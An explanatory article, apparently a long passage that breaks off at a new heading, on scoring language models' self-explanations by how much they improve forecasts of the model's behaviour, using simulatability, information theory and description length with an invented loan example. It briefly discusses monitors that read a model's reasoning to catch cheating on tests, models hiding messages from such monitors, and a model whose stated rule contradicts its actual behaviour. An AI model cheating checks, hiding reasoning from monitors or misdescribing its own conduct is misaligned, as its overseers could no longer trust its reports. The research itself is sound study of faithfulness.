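# Measuring a model's self-explanations by how well they predict its behaviour

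## What does it mean to judge an explanation by prediction?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every text that might follow. Chat assistants write their replies by drawing from those probabilities, one word or piece of a word at a time. The program is a neural network with up to hundreds of billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why it gave one answer rather than another. The model will explain its answer if asked, but it learned to write from human text and can produce a reasonable-sounding account of almost any decision. Some researchers therefore propose judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model does on other inputs, regardless of how reasonable it sounds.

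### Behaviour and self-explanation

A model assigns probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to output *y* after input *x*. Its behaviour is its outputs over a stated set of inputs. The set has to be stated because a model can be easy to predict on one set and hard to predict on another.

A model can also give different outputs to the same input from run to run (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*), so an experimenter has to decide what to record. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, recorded a single answer per input from each of 18 models. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, instead asked a model yes-or-no questions and recorded as its behaviour the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No".

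A self-explanation is text in which a model accounts for its own behaviour. For example, a model that screens loan applications may reason before it answers: "Income is 24,000 and the loan is 20,000. Repaying over three years would take more than a quarter of income, so decline." Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. The model may also answer first and then justify the answer: "Decline. The income was too low." Hong and Roth (2026) compare these two forms in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* and call the second a post-hoc explanation. Someone may also ask the model for a general rule for its decisions: "I decline applicants who earn less than twice what they want to borrow."

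In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) study similar rules and give an example of one that fails to predict the model's behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, and it answered that it would not respond to them. When they then asked it to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored, it complied.

The stated rule was plausible but a poor guide to the model's behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that two qualities of an explanation should be kept separate. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the output. Their example is a judge who sees a model's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation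 is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning that never took place, and the defendant bears the consequences. Self-explanations also carry this risk. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found them persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

Plausibility is easy to measure by asking readers. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody observes the decision process directly. Researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) puts it. Prediction is one such proxy, and researchers still disagree about how good it is.

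### One declined loan and a hundred forecasts

Suppose a bank's model receives an application with an income of 24,000, a requested loan of 20,000, four years in the current job and one missed payment. It outputs "Decline" and adds "The income was too low." This is the reference model, whose behaviour needs explaining. A predictor, which may be a person or a second model, then receives 100 counterfactual inputs. These are applications that match the original except in one or two entries, such as a higher income, a smaller loan or a clean payment record. For each one, the predictor gives a probability that the reference model approves it.

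The predictor goes through all 100 new applications twice, forecasting the decision on each. On the first pass it has the original application, the decision on it, and the new application. On the second pass it also has the sentence about income. The experimenter then compares both sets of forecasts with the reference model's decisions.

The predictor has to forecast what the model will decide, whether or not that decision is right. If the model declines a loan applicant who would have repaid in full, the correct forecast is still "decline".

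Say that the model approves 50 of the applications and declines 50, and that the predictor can do no better than guess on its first pass, so it gets 50 right. On the second pass it raises the chance of approval for applicants who earn more, and gets 80 right. Simulatability is how well a predictor can forecast the reference model's outputs. The simulatability gain is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it, here 30 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.)

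The predictor still misses 20, because "too low" could mean below a fixed threshold or too low for a loan of 20,000. An applicant with the same income who asks for 8,000 would be refused under the first reading but quite possibly approved under the second.

### Counting forecasts in bits

Accuracy throws away the predictor's confidence. A forecast of 51 percent and one of 99 percent count the same if they point the same way. Information theory has a finer score. If the predictor gave probability *q* to the decision that the model then made, the surprisal of that decision is

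−log₂ *q* bits.

Decisions to which the predictor gave probabilities of 100%, 50% and 25% have surprisals of 0, 1 and 2 bits. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their surprisals, so the score for the whole test is the sum of the surprisals for the 100 applications.

On the first pass, with even chances throughout, the total is 100 bits. On the second pass, the total depends on how sure the predictor was. The table is for a predictor that gave the same probability each time to the decision it favoured.

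| Pass | Probability on the favoured decision | Right out of 100 | Bits for each hit | Bits for each miss | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 0.50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100.0 |
| With the sentence | 0.80 | 80 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 72.2 |
| With the sentence | 0.90 | 80 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 78.6 |
| With the sentence | 0.99 | 80 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 134.0 |

The total is lowest when the stated confidence matches how often the predictor is right. With a stated confidence of 0.99, the predictor is right just as often, but its total is higher than it was with no explanation. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy and still increase the total number of bits if it makes the predictor overconfident.

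Surprisal scores a single outcome, and entropy is the average surprisal when it is calculated from the true probabilities. If the reference model approves an application in 90 percent of many runs, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. If the predictor gives approval a probability of 0.8, approvals still occur in 90 percent of runs, but the surprisals are calculated from the predictor's probabilities. Their average, called the cross-entropy, is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.52 bits. Cross-entropy is never less than entropy, and the two are equal only when the forecast matches the true probability. The difference, here about 0.05 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Mills and colleagues use as one measure of how far the predictor is from the model.

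The word "bits" is literal here. Suppose a sender knows the model's 100 decisions and wants to transmit them to a receiver who already has the applications. The simplest method is to send one binary digit per decision, 100 in all. But if both sides have the same predictor, they can agree on a code that gives short codewords to likely sequences of decisions and long codewords to unlikely ones.

A receiver can tell where each codeword ends if no codeword is the beginning of another. A code for three items might then use 0, 10 and 11. This rule limits the supply of short codewords. A codeword of length *L* uses up a share 2^(−*L*) of the supply, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. In this example, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Probabilities obey the same constraint, so every probability distribution has a code whose lengths are −log₂ of the probabilities, rounded up to whole digits, and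 every such code corresponds to a distribution. In *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Grünwald makes this correspondence the foundation of the subject.

Arithmetic coding is a practical way to do this, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes it step by step. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and splits it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for the first application. If the predictor gives approval 0.8, approval gets the interval from 0 to 0.8 and refusal gets the rest. The model approved, so the sender keeps the interval from 0 to 0.8. For the second application the predictor gives approval only 0.2, so approval gets 0 to 0.16 and refusal gets 0.16 to 0.8. The model refused, so the sender keeps the refusal interval, which has width 0.64. After 100 decisions, the width of the remaining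 interval is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to what happened. The sender transmits a binary number that identifies this interval, which takes −log₂ of the width in binary digits, give or take one or two. The receiver runs the same predictor, makes the same splits and reads off the decisions.

That length is the sum of the surprisals. A predictor whose forecasts total 72.2 bits of surprisal lets the sender transmit the decisions in about 73 or 74 binary digits, where the even-chance predictor needs 100. Better predictions, scored this way, therefore give a shorter description of the decisions. A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. Delétang and colleagues do this with ordinary file compressors such as gzip, by giving each continuation a probability that halves with every extra bit the compressor needs for it. The count of 73 or 74 digits leaves out the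 sentence about income, which a full description of the behaviour would have to include.

### From stepping through a model to forecasting it

The term "simulatability" is older than the loan-style test and originally meant something different. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used it for a property of the model alone. A model was simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. No large neural network comes close to meeting this standard, and Lipton noted that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can fail it too. Lipton treated explanations offered after the fact as a separate category. They may carry useful information without showing how the model works.

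In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed experiments to measure how well people can simulate a model. They objected that the field judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, the output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. They also distinguished global understanding of the patterns a model follows in general from local understanding of one decision, such as why a particular loan application was rejected. "The income was too low" answers that local question, and the 100 forecasts measure how far the answer also applies to other cases.

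Three years later, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) became the first paper to isolate what explanations contribute to such forecasts. Users predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, so any improvement had to come from the explanations. In the counterfactual test, users saw an altered input and predicted what the model would do with it, instead of having to invent the change themselves. The loan example has this form. Hase and Bansal also included the model's errors as often as its correct answers, so that users couldn't score well by answering the question correctly and ignoring the model. In the forward test, they kept the explained examples separate from the test items because an explanation of a test item often contains the model's output.

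They collected 2,166 responses from trained undergraduates on two tasks, judging whether a film review was positive and whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000. None of the five explanation methods was a self-explanation. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs around one input and reports the weights of a few features. Only two of the 20 comparisons in their main results showed a clear improvement. LIME raised accuracy on the census task by about 11 points, and a method that showed users the stored example most similar to the input, along with its important words or variables, raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by between 9 and 10 points. The other 18 comparisons were inconclusive. The two improvements also deserve some caution, because one would expect about one false positive in 20 comparisons at the usual five percent threshold.

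One of their failures shows the same gap as the example of the loan applicant who asks for 8,000. The model had judged a review positive, and the explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that judgement. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". Because the explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", it gave users no basis for predicting how the model would judge the altered one.

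Users also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy somewhere between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 5.2. As they acknowledge, this does not rule out a link, but it is a good reason not to use readers' approval as a substitute for testing their predictions.

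Later studies changed both the explanations and the predictor. Mills and colleagues replaced the human users with GPT-4, because tests on people are slow and expensive. They also included explanations written by the reference model itself. Hong and Roth, as well as Mayne and colleagues, use language models as predictors too, and compare predictions made with and without a self-explanation.

The principle behind such tests, as Mayne and colleagues state it, is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This suggests valuing a self-explanation by how much it improves a predictor's forecasts of the reference model on counterfactual inputs or, in coding terms, by how many bits it saves in describing that behaviour. Self-explanations do not always score well on this measure. Mayne and colleagues found gains for all 18 of their models, mostly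 on tabular records, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none on open-ended prompts for models without special training. Mills and colleagues defend the proposal as a necessary condition. A wholly faithful and complete explanation would allow accurate prediction, so if a capable predictor has the explanation and still forecasts badly, something in it is wrong or missing. But accurate forecasts alone do not show that the explanation describes how the model reached its decision.

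## How many bits does an explanation give the predictor?

In the loan test, the sentence about income saved a well-calibrated predictor 27.8 of 100 bits, or 0.278 bits per application. When the forecasts are the best possible ones, information theory calls the average saving conditional mutual information. Write *X* for everything the predictor has on the first pass: the original application, the decision on it and the new application. Write *E* for the explanation and *B* for the model's behaviour on the new application. Then

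*I*(*B*; *E* | *X*) = *H*(*B* | *X*) − *H*(*B* | *X*, *E*).

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the decision for someone who knows *X*. The second is the entropy that remains after that person also reads the explanation. The difference is never negative, because a forecaster who uses the true probabilities cannot do worse on average by learning more, and it cannot exceed the first term. A decision to approve or decline has at most one bit of entropy, so an explanation can provide at most one bit per application.

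### Why an all-powerful observer learns nothing

Both entropies depend on what the observer already knows. Suppose the observer has the reference model's parameters and can run it, and the model always gives the same output for the same input. The observer can then run the model on the new application and see the decision, so *H*(*B* | *X*) is zero. The second term lies between zero and the first, so it is also zero, and the explanation gives the observer zero bits. This holds whether the explanation is "The income was too low", a false account, or a complete and accurate statement of the model's rule.

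Even when the model's answers are random, an explanation from an earlier run on another application still gives the observer zero bits. If the model approves an application in 90 percent of runs, the observer still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, but the earlier explanation carries no information about how the random draws will fall this time. The exception is reasoning that comes before the answer in the same run. The reasoning might focus on the low income in one run and on the steady job in the next, and even an observer who can calculate the odds of each has to read the text to find out which happened.

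If the observer did not have the model's parameters, the explanation might help to narrow down which model the observer is facing. Its value would then depend on the observer's prior over possible models, and nobody can write down such a prior for a large neural network.

An observer with unlimited computing time would also learn as much from an obscurely written explanation as from a clear one. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding. A unique number for each sentence therefore carries as much mutual information as a neural network's detailed representation of the sentence. By this measure, an encrypted explanation that would take a thousand years to crack is as good as the plain text.

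### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, repair the definition by stating who does the forecasting. They fix a class *V* of predictors, each of which turns what it receives into a probability for every possible outcome. The class might contain all linear formulas, or every version of a certain neural network that training could produce. In place of the entropy they put the lowest average surprisal that the class can reach:

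*H*ᵥ(*B* | *X*) = the minimum, over predictors *f* in *V*, of the average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*B*).

Usable information, or V-information, is the drop in this number when the predictor receives something more. Xu and colleagues compare a predictor that receives *X* with one that receives nothing. An explanation comes on top of an input, so it needs the conditional form that Hewitt and colleagues added:

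*I*ᵥ(*E* → *B* | *X*) = *H*ᵥ(*B* | *X*) − *H*ᵥ(*B* | *X*, *E*).

Hewitt and colleagues used a conditional test to study the internal layers of language models. Researchers often train a small classifier to read a word's part of speech from a layer, then subtract the score of a classifier that sees only the word. This subtraction can mislead. A layer might encode the part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. The layer would then score lower than the word, because such ambiguity is rare, even though all its information adds to what the word provides. Hewitt and colleagues therefore gave the word to both classifiers and the layer to only one. In the language model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but the conditional test showed that only the information already available from the word fades.

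An explanation tested by itself would have the same problem. "The income was too low" helps the predictor predict the decision on a new application only if the predictor can see the income on that application.

Xu and colleagues require the class to include predictors that disregard the extra input, a condition they call optional ignorance. A useless explanation then does no harm, and usable information cannot fall below zero. Merely prompting a language model for forecasts does not meet this condition, because the class then has a single member, which may follow a bad explanation. The loan predictor that stated 0.99 each time needed 34 more bits with the sentence than without it. A class that also contained more cautious versions of this predictor would have recovered the saving of 27.8 bits.

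If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Enlarging the class never raises either of the two entropies, but it can raise or lower the difference between them. An explanation provides no usable information to a predictor too simple to read it, but some to a more capable one. It again provides none if the class includes the reference model itself, which can already make the predictions without it. The number of bits an explanation provides therefore depends on the class of predictors, and a reported figure means little unless that class is specified.

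### How computation can add usable information

The data processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation on *X* can raise its Shannon information about *B*. A calculation can, however, raise usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. A predictor built for ordinary language gets almost nothing from the encrypted text but can learn a great deal once someone has decrypted it. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating information, in violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that the inequality still holds, since computation only makes existing information more usable. This description is more careful, because the inequality concerns Shannon information, which decryption leaves unchanged.

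*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of information can differ. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that no reasonably fast program can tell from coin flips. Cryptographers believe such generators exist. If the seed has *k* binary digits and the output has *n*, the output's Shannon entropy is only *k* bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to fast programs, the corresponding quantity is almost *n* bits.

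Suppose the explanation is the seed. An observer who knows the generator can use a 256-bit seed to compute a million bits of output exactly, so the seed removes almost a million bits of uncertainty, not counting its own length. An accurate self-explanation could help in a similar way. The model's parameters already determine how it treats every application, but the predictor cannot work through them, and a sentence describing the rule means it doesn't have to.

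### The loan example, case by case

Usable information is an average over cases. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a value for each single case, which they call pointwise V-information. Applied to an explanation, it is

log₂ (probability of the actual decision with the explanation ÷ its probability without).

Suppose the predictor gives the model's actual decision a probability of 0.6 on the first pass and 0.9 on the second. The gain is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. If this happens for all 100 applications, the explanation gives the predictor 58.5 bits in total. The simulatability gain is still zero, because a probability of 0.6 is already enough to pick the right decision, so accuracy is 100 percent on both passes.

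A few confident mistakes can cancel this gain. If the explanation leads the predictor to give the actual decision a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.6, the surprisal rises from 0.74 bits to 6.64, and this loss of 5.9 bits offsets the gain from about ten good cases.

| Misses at 0.01, out of 100 | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it | Total gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 58.5 |
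| 1 | 100% | 99% | 52.0 |
| 9 | 100% | 91% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | −6.4 |

The gain of 58.5 bits in the top row may be misleading. A predictor that is right 100 times out of 100 while stating a probability of 0.6 is much too cautious. If the class *V* includes a more confident copy of it, that copy would have needed almost no bits even without the explanation, and the usable information would be close to zero. The explanation changed this predictor's confidence but may not have added any information it lacked. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can use a separate set of cases to calibrate the stated probabilities from both passes to the actual hit rates before comparing them.

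Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the tenth round of training, usable information on unseen sentence pairs, measured in bits, was at its lowest for all four models, while accuracy had slipped only slightly from its peak. The models gave the correct labels lower and lower probabilities long before they began to choose wrong ones.

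The values for single cases were also informative. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, some of those with the most negative values were mislabelled. In a test of explanations, strongly negative values would similarly identify the inputs on which the explanation misled the predictor.

### How much accuracy a bit can buy

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a limit on the accuracy that a given amount of information can bring. In their setting, a model reads a prompt *X*, writes its reasoning *Z* and then produces an output *O*. A monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning and predicts an attribute *Y* of the output, such as whether a computer program cheats on its tests. Let δ be the accuracy of the best possible monitor minus the accuracy of the best one that sees only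 the prompt. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)),

with the information in nats, the unit that belongs to natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits.

The proof starts with the best monitor, which picks the most likely value of *Y*, so its expected accuracy on a case is the largest probability in its forecast. Reading the reasoning changes the forecast, and the largest probability can rise by at most the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits this sum to the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. Averaged over prompts and reasoning texts, this divergence is the conditional mutual information, and moving the average inside the square root can only raise the limit.

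These steps don't depend on *Z* being reasoning, so the bound also holds for an explanation *E* and a decision *B*. If the loan forecasts of 0.5 and 0.8 are the best possible, the information is 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats, and the bound on the gain is 62 percentage points. The actual gain was 30 points. The bound can be tightened because probabilities add up to one. When one rises, the others must fall by the same total, so the largest can rise by at most half the sum of the absolute changes. This halves the bound to 31 points, close to the actual gain.

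Anwar and colleagues also work out how much information a given accuracy requires. For a yes-or-no attribute that starts at even odds, the minimum is 0.119 bits for 70 percent accuracy, 0.531 for 90 percent and 0.919 for 99 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore takes more than three times as much information as going from 50 to 70 percent.

These results apply to the best possible monitor. A real predictor can gain far more than the bound allows, because its forecasts without the explanation may be poor. The explanation gives no information to an observer who can run the loan model, so the bound is zero, but an ordinary reader of the same explanation may gain 30 points.

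The formula does not give a valid limit on the accuracy gain if we put usable information into it. For example, a class of predictors could be restricted to probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51. Without an explanation, they guess at 0.50. With one, they assign 0.51 to the right decision every time, so accuracy rises by 50 points. The usable information is log₂(0.51/0.50), or about 0.029 bits, and the formula would allow a gain of at most 20 points for that amount.

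Reasoning can also be informative about the output without being informative about the attribute that matters. Anwar and colleagues split the information accordingly:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

For instance, if the loan model writes a letter to the applicant, its reasoning might determine the letter's tone but have no bearing on whether the letter grants the loan. All the information would then be in the last term, and the reasoning would not help a monitor predict the decision.

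A real monitor falls short of the best one for two reasons. Anwar and colleagues treat it as first estimating which outputs are likely to follow the reasoning, then judging whether each has the attribute. The error in the first step is the information gap, which is the average divergence between the model's true output probabilities and the monitor's estimate of them. The error in the second step is the elicitation error, which is the average divergence between the correct judgement of an output and the monitor's. The monitor's total error is at most the sum of the two, and its accuracy is below the best by at most the square root of twice the total error.

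There is an information gap if a reader of the loan model's reasoning doesn't realise that "the income is tight but the job is steady" usually leads to an approval. A reader might also correctly expect the letter to offer a smaller loan but wrongly count the offer as a refusal, which is an elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. When a model monitors its own reasoning, the information gap disappears, because the monitor's output probabilities are the model's own.

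Their claims all concern reasoning and output from the same run. In the loan test, the explanation comes from one application and the forecast concerns another. This makes the first step harder, because the predictor has to estimate what the model would write about an applicant not mentioned in the explanation.

### Estimating the bits

An experimenter has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of cases. The most direct method is to train predictors and compare their average surprisals. Ethayarajh and colleagues train one copy of a model with the input and another with an empty text instead, then subtract the first copy's average surprisal on unseen cases from the second's. To measure what an explanation adds, one would train the first copy on *X* and *E* and the second on *X* alone. Training may miss the best predictor in the class, so each average tends to be too high. The difference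 between them can be too high or too low. If the copy without the explanation is poorly trained, for example, the explanation looks more useful than it is.

Chance adds to the error. In the loan test with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.8, the predictor gains 0.68 bits when it is right and loses 1.32 bits when it is wrong. Over 100 independent applications, the average gain of 0.278 bits has a standard error of 0.08 bits.

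Xu and colleagues prove a much looser guarantee that also covers the search for the best predictor in the class. If no forecast probability is below 0.01, one of the two terms in their error limit is already 2.25 nats for 100 cases at 90 percent confidence, while the entropy of the decision is at most 0.69 nats. Reducing that term to 0.1 nats would take about 51,000 cases.

Contrastive estimates instead compare an output's own reasoning with other reasoning that the model could have written. Anwar and colleagues let the model produce 16 reasoning texts for the same prompt, each followed by an output. They take one output *o* and its reasoning *z* and compute

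log₂ (probability of *o* after *z* ÷ average probability of *o* after each of the 16 texts).

Suppose the model always refuses after eight of the texts and always approves after the other eight. A refusal then has probability 1 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.5 across all sixteen texts, so the estimate is 1 bit.

The average includes the output's own reasoning, so it is always at least a sixteenth of the numerator. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 16, which limits the estimate to log₂ 16, or 4 bits. With *K* samples, the limit is log₂ *K* bits. Four bits are plenty for a yes-or-no decision, but for a computer program or a long letter, the reasoning may determine dozens of bits of the output, and the estimate will still be at most 4. On average, the estimate is a lower bound on the Shannon information between reasoning and output. Because Anwar and colleagues compute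 it from the model's own probabilities, it is not evidence that anyone else could extract that information from the text.

Nearest-neighbour estimates suit explanations that consist of a few numbers. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as one that places a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. The researchers recorded whether each answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. Attribution methods, which are algorithms rather than self-explanations, then scored how much each word in the passage had contributed to the answer.

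Sun and colleagues kept the five highest scores for each case and looked up the five other cases with the most similar scores. If four of those five cases had answers from the passage, the researchers set the probability of such an answer to 0.8, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. They averaged these entropies and calculated what share of the original uncertainty the scores had removed. For single contradictory passages, scores from masking one word at a time removed about 20 percent in half of the combinations of model and dataset. A method that uses the model's internal attention weights removed about 16.5 percent.

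With so few neighbours, this calculation makes even random scores look informative. Five coin flips often come out four to one or five to nothing. If both kinds of answer are equally common and the scores are random, the average entropy is about 0.83 bits instead of 1, which looks like a 17 percent reduction. An experimenter can check for this by shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is prone to overfitting, and they found similar trends with a second measure based on code length.

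### An early attempt with written explanations

Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, applied several of these estimators to explanations in ordinary language. They gave ChatGPT two sentences and the correct label for their relationship, then had it complete a phrase such as "The label is contradiction because". Because ChatGPT was explaining a label it had been given, the results do not measure self-explanation. Zhu and Rudzicz converted each text into a list of numbers and estimated the explanation's relevance, which they defined as the mutual information between the sentences and the explanation. They also estimated its informativeness, the usable information it gave a simple linear predictor about the label.

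The researchers tried six estimators of relevance. Their average results on the same data ranged from −197 nats, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative, to 1.42 million. The researchers settled on a contrastive estimator called InfoNCE, which varied least and averaged 2.06 nats, but it was inaccurate. On artificial data with true values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, its mean squared error was 41.08, compared with 44 for answering zero every time. The highest relevance scores for ChatGPT's explanations were 4.1589 nats, which is the estimator's ceiling, the natural logarithm of the batch size of 64.

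Informativeness was close to zero. Zhu and Rudzicz measured −0.002 nats when they used OpenAI's software to turn the texts into numbers, and 0.032 nats when they used RoBERTa. Three equally common labels have an entropy of 1.10 nats, so the higher figure is about 3 percent of the information in the label, even though ChatGPT was given the label when it wrote. The linear predictor probably missed much of what a person would have seen in the text.

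Zhu and Rudzicz also left the two sentences out of this calculation, so it does not show what the explanation adds for a reader who already has them. The calculation does not penalise an explanation that merely repeats the label, and a better predictor would have given such an explanation a very high score. They cite an earlier measure, REV, that instead compares each explanation with a vacuous one.

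## When does an explanation shorten the whole description of behaviour?

The savings counted so far leave out the cost of sending the explanation, which the receiver needs in order to reproduce the forecasts. The minimum description length principle adds this cost to that of the decisions:

*L*(*E*) + *L*(*B* | *X*, *E*).

*L*(*E*) is the number of bits for the explanation. *B* now stands for all the decisions in the test, and *L*(*B* | *X*, *E*) is the number of bits they take when both sides use the explanation to forecast them. Statisticians call this combination a two-part code. The explanation shortens the whole description if *L*(*E*) + *L*(*B* | *X*, *E*) is smaller than *L*(*B* | *X*), the number of bits the decisions take without the explanation.

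### Paying for the explanation

Suppose the sentence about income takes 40 bits to encode and raises the predicted probability of each actual decision from 0.6 to 0.9. It then saves 0.585 bits per application, which comes to 39.8 bits after 68 applications and 40.4 after 69. Including the sentence therefore shortens the whole description once there are at least 69 applications.

| Applications | Bits with no explanation | Bits with the sentence, including its 40 | Bits with a list of the decisions as the explanation |
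|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 | 41.5 | 10 |
| 68 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 68 |
| 69 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 69 |
| 100 | 73.7 | 55.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 737.0 | 192.0 | 1,000 |

The last column shows why the total must include the length of the explanation. A list of all the decisions leaves the predictor with no uncertainty, so no explanation could beat it if length didn't count. At one bit per entry, the list makes the total description longer than it would be with no explanation.

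The break-even point is only as reliable as the saving per case. The predictor in this example is overcautious, and the sentence would never shorten the whole description for a better-calibrated copy of it. This problem does not arise for the predictor that guesses at even odds without the sentence and is right 80 percent of the time with it. There, the sentence saves 0.278 bits per application and shortens the whole description from the 144th application on.

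In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) describe an even more extreme explanation than the list, namely the model itself. They score rules that predict features of a model's output by their mutual information with the output. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the model itself gets the highest score. They call this case degenerate because the rule predicts everything without helping anyone understand the model. They therefore add the rule's length to α times the remaining entropy, where α is a weight. If α is the number of cases, this sum is the two-part total, and more cases justify a longer rule.

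The model itself is a very long explanation of its behaviour. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. If sending the model removed all 0.737 bits of uncertainty about each loan decision, it would shorten the whole description only after about 76 billion applications.

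Researchers who study networks' internals have used the same accounting. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) count the bits needed to send these features for GPT-2, an early language model. A typical autoencoder, with 65 active features out of 25,000, needs 1,405 bits for each token (a word or piece of a word), while the raw activity needs 5,376. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the autoencoder reconstructs the activity only approximately.

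A dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. This is another table of answers. Naming one entry takes about 2,006 bits by Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula. (They print 13,993 because they multiply two terms that the formula adds.) Describing the dictionary itself would take vastly more. When they trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, the shortest description used features that resembled pen strokes, while sparser versions had features that resembled whole digits from the training images.

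An explanation can give a short total description without capturing a rule. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that a hypothesis that allows only the observed data can always reach the minimum total. For 69 applications, the sentence and the remaining corrections take 50.5 bits. Someone could combine them into a 50.5-bit program that prints the 69 decisions and call that program the explanation. The total would be the same, but the program would not predict the 70th decision. The way to avoid this is to look for a description that is almost as short overall and whose first part, the explanation, is simple. Testing the explanation on new cases also guards against the problem.

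### The price of a sentence

The explanation's length of 40 bits was an assumption. "The income was too low." has 23 characters, which take 161 bits in the 7-bit code for plain English text. At that length, the sentence shortens the whole description from the 276th application on. If the bank and the predictor have agreed on a list of 16 standard reasons, the sentence's number on the list takes 4 bits and shortens the description from the seventh application on. If they share a language model that gives the sentence a probability of one in a thousand, the sentence takes about 10 bits and shortens the description from the 18th application on.

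All three lengths are legitimate, because every code corresponds to a probability distribution. A length of 40 bits means that the code gives the sentence a probability of about one in a trillion. The two sides have to fix the code before they see the explanation. Otherwise anyone could give a favourite explanation a one-bit codeword. Switching to another general-purpose code changes the length by at most the length of a translation program. This difference matters less as the number of cases grows, but it can decide the result of a test with 100 applications.

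The number of bits needed to send an explanation also depends on the predictor's prior probabilities. A predictor that already assigns a high probability to banks refusing people on low incomes would give the sentence a high probability too, so sending it would take few bits. The sentence would also save few bits, because the predictor would already have forecast refusals for those applicants.

An explanation can never save an ideal predictor more bits than it takes to state. Suppose the predictor starts with eight possible rules and considers them equally likely, so naming the right one takes 3 bits. Without the name, it can average the forecasts of all eight rules, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. It then gives any series of decisions at least one eighth of the probability that the right rule alone would give. Its description of the decisions is therefore at most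 3 bits longer than if it had known the rule from the start, however many decisions there are.

An explanation can thus shorten the whole description only if the predictor falls short of this ideal. Real predictors do, because they cannot work through every possible explanation and average the forecasts. The predictor in the loan test also never sees the other decisions, so it cannot infer which rule fits. As with usable information, the explanation's value comes from inferences that the predictor could not have made by itself.

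### Letting the predictor learn from earlier decisions

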